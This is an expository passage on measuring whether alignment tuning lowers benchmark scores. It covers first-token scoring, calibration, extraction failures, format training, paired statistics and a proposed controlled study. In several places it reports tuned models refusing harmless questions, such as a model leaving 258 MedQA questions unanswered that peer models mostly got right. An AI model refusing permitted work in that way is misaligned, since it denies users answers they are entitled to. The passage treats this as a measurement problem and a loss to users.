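The most direct evidence of a mismatch comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*. They gave six chat models the MMLU questions and recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token of the reply. Then they let each model write its reply and had a trained classifier identify the option it had chosen. Five of the models are shown here, with all figures in per cent:

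| Model | Two methods disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2, 7 billion | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

For the smallest Llama model, the two methods gave different answers on half the questions, and the first-token score was six points lower. A researcher who compared only first-token scores before and after tuning could easily mistake this gap for an alignment tax.

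Tuned models often open with a word such as "Sure", which leaves the answer letters only a small share of the first-token probability. The first token may also match an answer letter without being an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which first-token scoring counts as A.

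Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, propose a simple diagnostic, option mass, which is the total probability of the options' first tokens. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The evaluator's program picks A and, after rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1, reports 50% confidence. But the option mass is only 0.04, so 96% of the time the model would have started its answer with something else.

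Guo and colleagues tried this on a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from five numbers. On a small Qwen 3 model, the five numbers together had a median probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median rose above 0.999. The forecasts improved far less, with three Qwen 3 models going from an average of 0.49 to 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. A high option mass therefore shows that a model is using the expected format, but it is a poor measure of how good its answers are.

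Few evaluation prompts are this confusing, but low option mass also occurs with simple ones. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), tuned models had to name a number from a range of 30, and their probability of giving any valid number varied from 0.21 to nearly 1 in the main analysis. In conditions that the analysis excluded, it fell to 0.002, and for one Mistral model it was below 0.0001.

Both the base and tuned models should be scored on their first tokens and on their written answers. If only the first-token score falls, tuning seems to have changed how the model begins its reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers are also more stable when the wording of the prompt changes. Including solved examples in the prompt helps too, provided they are real questions with varied answers. When Wang, Ma and colleagues put a dummy example ending in "Answer: C" before a set of opinion questions,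 the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter first.

The mismatch found by Wang, Ma and colleagues concerns answer letters. The drops in OpenAI's HellaSwag scores came from scoring whole endings, a method that an opening "Sure" doesn't affect, so the mismatch can't simply explain them.

### Overconfidence after tuning

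A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

If a base model is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% of them right, its calibration error is zero. If tuning raises its confidence to 95% without changing its accuracy, its calibration error rises to 0.25.

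OpenAI first reported this kind of overconfidence in GPT-4, whose exam average stayed level through tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports it across different models after RLHF and DPO. Preference tuning trains a model to favour certain responses very strongly, and this carries over to multiple-choice questions. In that paper, further training restored calibration without lowering performance, which is good evidence that confidence and accuracy can change independently.

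Besides preference tuning, reasoning training with verifiable rewards also worsens overconfidence, according to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). That paper also measured calibration errors above 0.3 in base models on mathematics, whereas *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple choice. So whether tuning worsens calibration that was good to begin with depends partly on the test.

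If the evaluator samples answers, tuning can change accuracy without changing which option the model ranks first. Say a model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. If tuning squares these values and rescales them, they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Picking the most probable option gives the right answer both times, but sampling gives it 50% of the time before tuning and 66% afterwards, without any new knowledge. On questions where a wrong option is the most probable, the same change can lower sampled accuracy. Evaluators can rule this out by also scoring both models on their most probable answer.

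### Refusals and unreadable answers

Most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows that this can badly distort a score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 missed 258 questions on the medical test MedQA, but the three other models in the comparison all answered 215 of those correctly. On the questions it answered, Fable 5 was right 96.6% of the time, at least as good as the other models' 94.3% to 96.0%.

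Dropping refused questions can inflate a model's score if it refuses the hard ones. That seems unlikely here, since the other models found most of the missed questions easy, but asking the refused questions again is a better check. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does this with a second, simpler prompt that presses the model to answer. When the model answered a question under two different prompts, its answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time, so the new prompt seems to change little besides the refusals.

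A tuned model can also lose points by answering "I don't know" where a base model guesses. If this happens on 40 four-option questions, the base model will get about ten right and the tuned model none. On a 1,000-question test, that lowers the tuned model's score by about one percentage point, though it may be just as capable.

Evaluators also treat unreadable answers in different ways. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong, and the extraction program can't read the other 50 answers, counting those 50 as wrong gives a score of 70%. One of the tests examined in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) leaves unreadable answers out, which would give 73.7%. *ABCD* (2026) replaces a missing answer with a random choice, which would give about 70.5% on a ten-option test.

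The number of points lost to scoring errors depends on the model and the task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 tuned models to finish with the words "Final answer:" and scored the responses with both a pattern-matching program and a judge model that agreed with human raters on 97.5% of answers. On open mathematics problems, the program's score for the largest Llama 3 was 30 points below the judge's, nearly all because the program found no answer to extract. On multiple-choice questions, the same model lost about one point. The largest Gemma 3 lost 11 points in mathematics, mostly because the program extracted the answer but failed to match it to the answer key.

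A person or a judge model should therefore read the failed answers from both models. Some will be real failures that a better extraction rule wouldn't fix. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked a sample of responses and found few unreadable ones. Of those, 47% contained several contradictory answers and 22% were pathological output such as endless repetition.

### Practice in the test's format

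Tuning data can teach a benchmark's format without containing any of its questions, as probably happened when DPO doubled one Llama 3 model's HellaSwag score. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this kind of training can raise scores. They compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K with the same pretraining compute. After they trained every model on the same large set of multiple-choice or mathematics questions, the advantage shrank to about half a point on each test.

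On AI2 ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored the text of each option, but they had a large one when the same options were listed with letters. Memorising the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the advantage more likely came from practice with lettered questions.

Their remedy, giving both models the same training on the task before testing them, also suits a comparison before and after alignment tuning. However, the extra training might restore a skill that tuning had damaged. If a gap closes after a few dozen examples, the skill was probably still there, but if it takes hundreds of thousands, as in the mathematics set used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the model may have relearned it.

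### Shorter reasoning and repeated attempts

A tuned model that stops reasoning early may fail problems it could solve with more steps. To check for this, the evaluator can set the same generous token limit before and after tuning, record how many solutions reach it, and compare accuracy at several lengths. Tight limits also cause errors. In *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026), almost every answer was readable in most settings, but one tuned model left many competition problems without a readable answer when limited to 128 to 512 tokens.

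Sampling several answers tests whether a correct solution is still within reach. If a model has an independent chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has probability *p* = 0.2 of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. A base and a tuned model that score differently on the first attempt but the same after ten probably differ in which solution they tend to produce first. This comparison works only for open-ended questions, because blind guessing on a four-option test would find the right answer at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time.

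Tuned models also vary their answers less, so repeated samples may be near copies. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 gave one opening token a probability of 0.995 on GSM8K problems. At that probability, ten samples would all start the same way about 95% of the time. When the model was forced to start with other tokens, it solved nearly as many problems. An opening's probability was thus almost unrelated to whether it led to a correct solution, and forcing a few different openings gives a fairer picture of what the model can do.

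### A paired test on 1,000 questions

*EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For two versions of one model, the test is short enough to do by hand. Suppose 1,000 questions give these invented results:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 620 | 80 |
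| **Base model wrong** | 40 | 260 |

The base model scores 70% and the tuned model 66%, a drop of four points. The 880 questions on which they agree say nothing about which is better. If tuning made no difference, the other 120 should split about evenly, and the paired statistic measures how far they are from doing so:

(80 − 40) / √(80 + 40) = 3.65

Values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to chance, so the score has really changed. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give only 1.92, which is too low to detect the change.

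Now suppose that someone reads the tuned model's 80 losses and finds that 30 are refusals or unreadable answers. Without them, the statistic is

(50 − 40) / √(50 + 40) = 1.05

The remaining loss is not statistically significant, but it could still be real, since a 95% interval runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about three.

The reader also has to check the base model's failures. If the base model's answer was unreadable on 20 of the 40 questions that only the tuned model got right, the reader must exclude those 20 as well. The statistic then becomes (50 − 20) / √70, or 3.59, which is again evidence of a loss. Base models often ignore the requested format, so auditing only the tuned model can hide a real decline.

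Recovering the missing answers is even better than deleting them. If the tuned model gets 24 of its 30 missing answers right when asked again, and the base model had no unreadable answers, then 56 questions favour the base model and 40 favour the tuned one. The statistic is then 1.63, still short of 2.

### The loss as users see it

One objection is that all these corrections explain away failures that people actually encounter. Someone who asks a harmless medical question and gets a refusal isn't helped by the fact that the model knew the answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important capability in itself, but they want it measured separately from mathematics or reading.

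The software around a model can also affect the answers users get. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their public chat pages and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. They ran each question five times, on tests that included HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The chat pages scored 3.4 points lower on average. Companies don't disclose exactly which model answers on a chat page, so part of the gap could come from a different version. If the versions did match, users were getting worse answers from the same weights, and the difference would not appear in scores measured only through the programming interface.

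This objection seems right for refusals, and any account of a model's usefulness should include the loss. Whether an answer is unreadable depends on who or what reads it. A person can easily understand "that leaves the baker 22 rolls", but a program that expects only a number may fail to parse it. Neither refusals nor unreadable answers show whether tuning damaged reasoning, which would need a different repair.

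Publishing more than one score serves both customers and researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 can pass questions flagged by its safety filters to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this happen in about 8% of its tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, at or near the top with the older model's help, and much lower when refusals counted as failures. A customer choosing a system needs the score with the older model's help if the fallback is switched on, and the score that counts refusals as failures if it is off. A researcher studying reasoning needs the score on the questions Fable 5 answered itself, along with the number of questions left out.

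### A controlled study

To isolate the effect of alignment tuning, researchers would start from one model that has been through SFT and scores well above chance but below the maximum on every test. They would make several copies and give them different training:

- preference tuning
- safety tuning
- neutral training matched to each of these, with the same method, number of steps, learning rate and answer length

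For DPO, the neutral data could be pairs of equally good answers, with one of each pair marked as chosen at random. For safety tuning, it could be harmless requests with ordinary answers. The quantity of interest is then

effect of alignment = mean score after alignment tuning − mean score after matched neutral training

The neutral copies matter because any further training can change a score, as both rounds did in the experiment by Saha and colleagues.

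Comparing two kinds of training requires several runs of each with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63 points. That is small enough to distinguish a two-point effect from variation between runs, but not a one-point effect. The choice of test questions adds uncertainty that more runs can't reduce.

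The choice of learning rate may explain part of the disagreement about the safety tax. For each version of a model, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) chose the rate that worked best on the tuning task, and only then looked at ten other benchmarks. Researchers studying alignment tuning could likewise choose the rate by the alignment result and use the same rate for the matched neutral copies.

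The tests should cover commonsense and abstract reasoning. PIQA and WinoGrande would be enough for commonsense reasoning. The abstract reasoning tests should use puzzles that a mid-sized model can partly solve, such as tracking swapped objects or finding simple grid rules, and generating new puzzles would avoid contamination. The researchers would give every copy the same questions with and without the chat template, with and without solved examples, and under both scoring methods where the test allows it. They would save the full answers so that others could count refusals and unreadable replies.

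*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) carries out a small part of this plan. It varies the components of the refusals in safety-tuning data and finds negligible differences on HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA, AI2 ARC and GSM8K. This is evidence that the make-up of a refusal need not affect those scores. However, the paper only compares versions of safety tuning with each other, so it can't show how safety tuning affects scores relative to neutral training. It also includes no abstract puzzles.

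In the full study, a loss of ability would show up as a gap between the aligned and neutral copies that persists across seeds and scoring methods, remains when researchers add solved examples or repeat the request, and appears on new questions. A gap that disappears when they add the template or ask a second time would point to a change in how the model responds. A gap on only one type of test, such as grid puzzles but not swapped objects, would be the hardest to interpret. It could be a narrow loss of reasoning or a new difficulty with reading grids, and researchers would need to test more variants of the puzzles to tell which.
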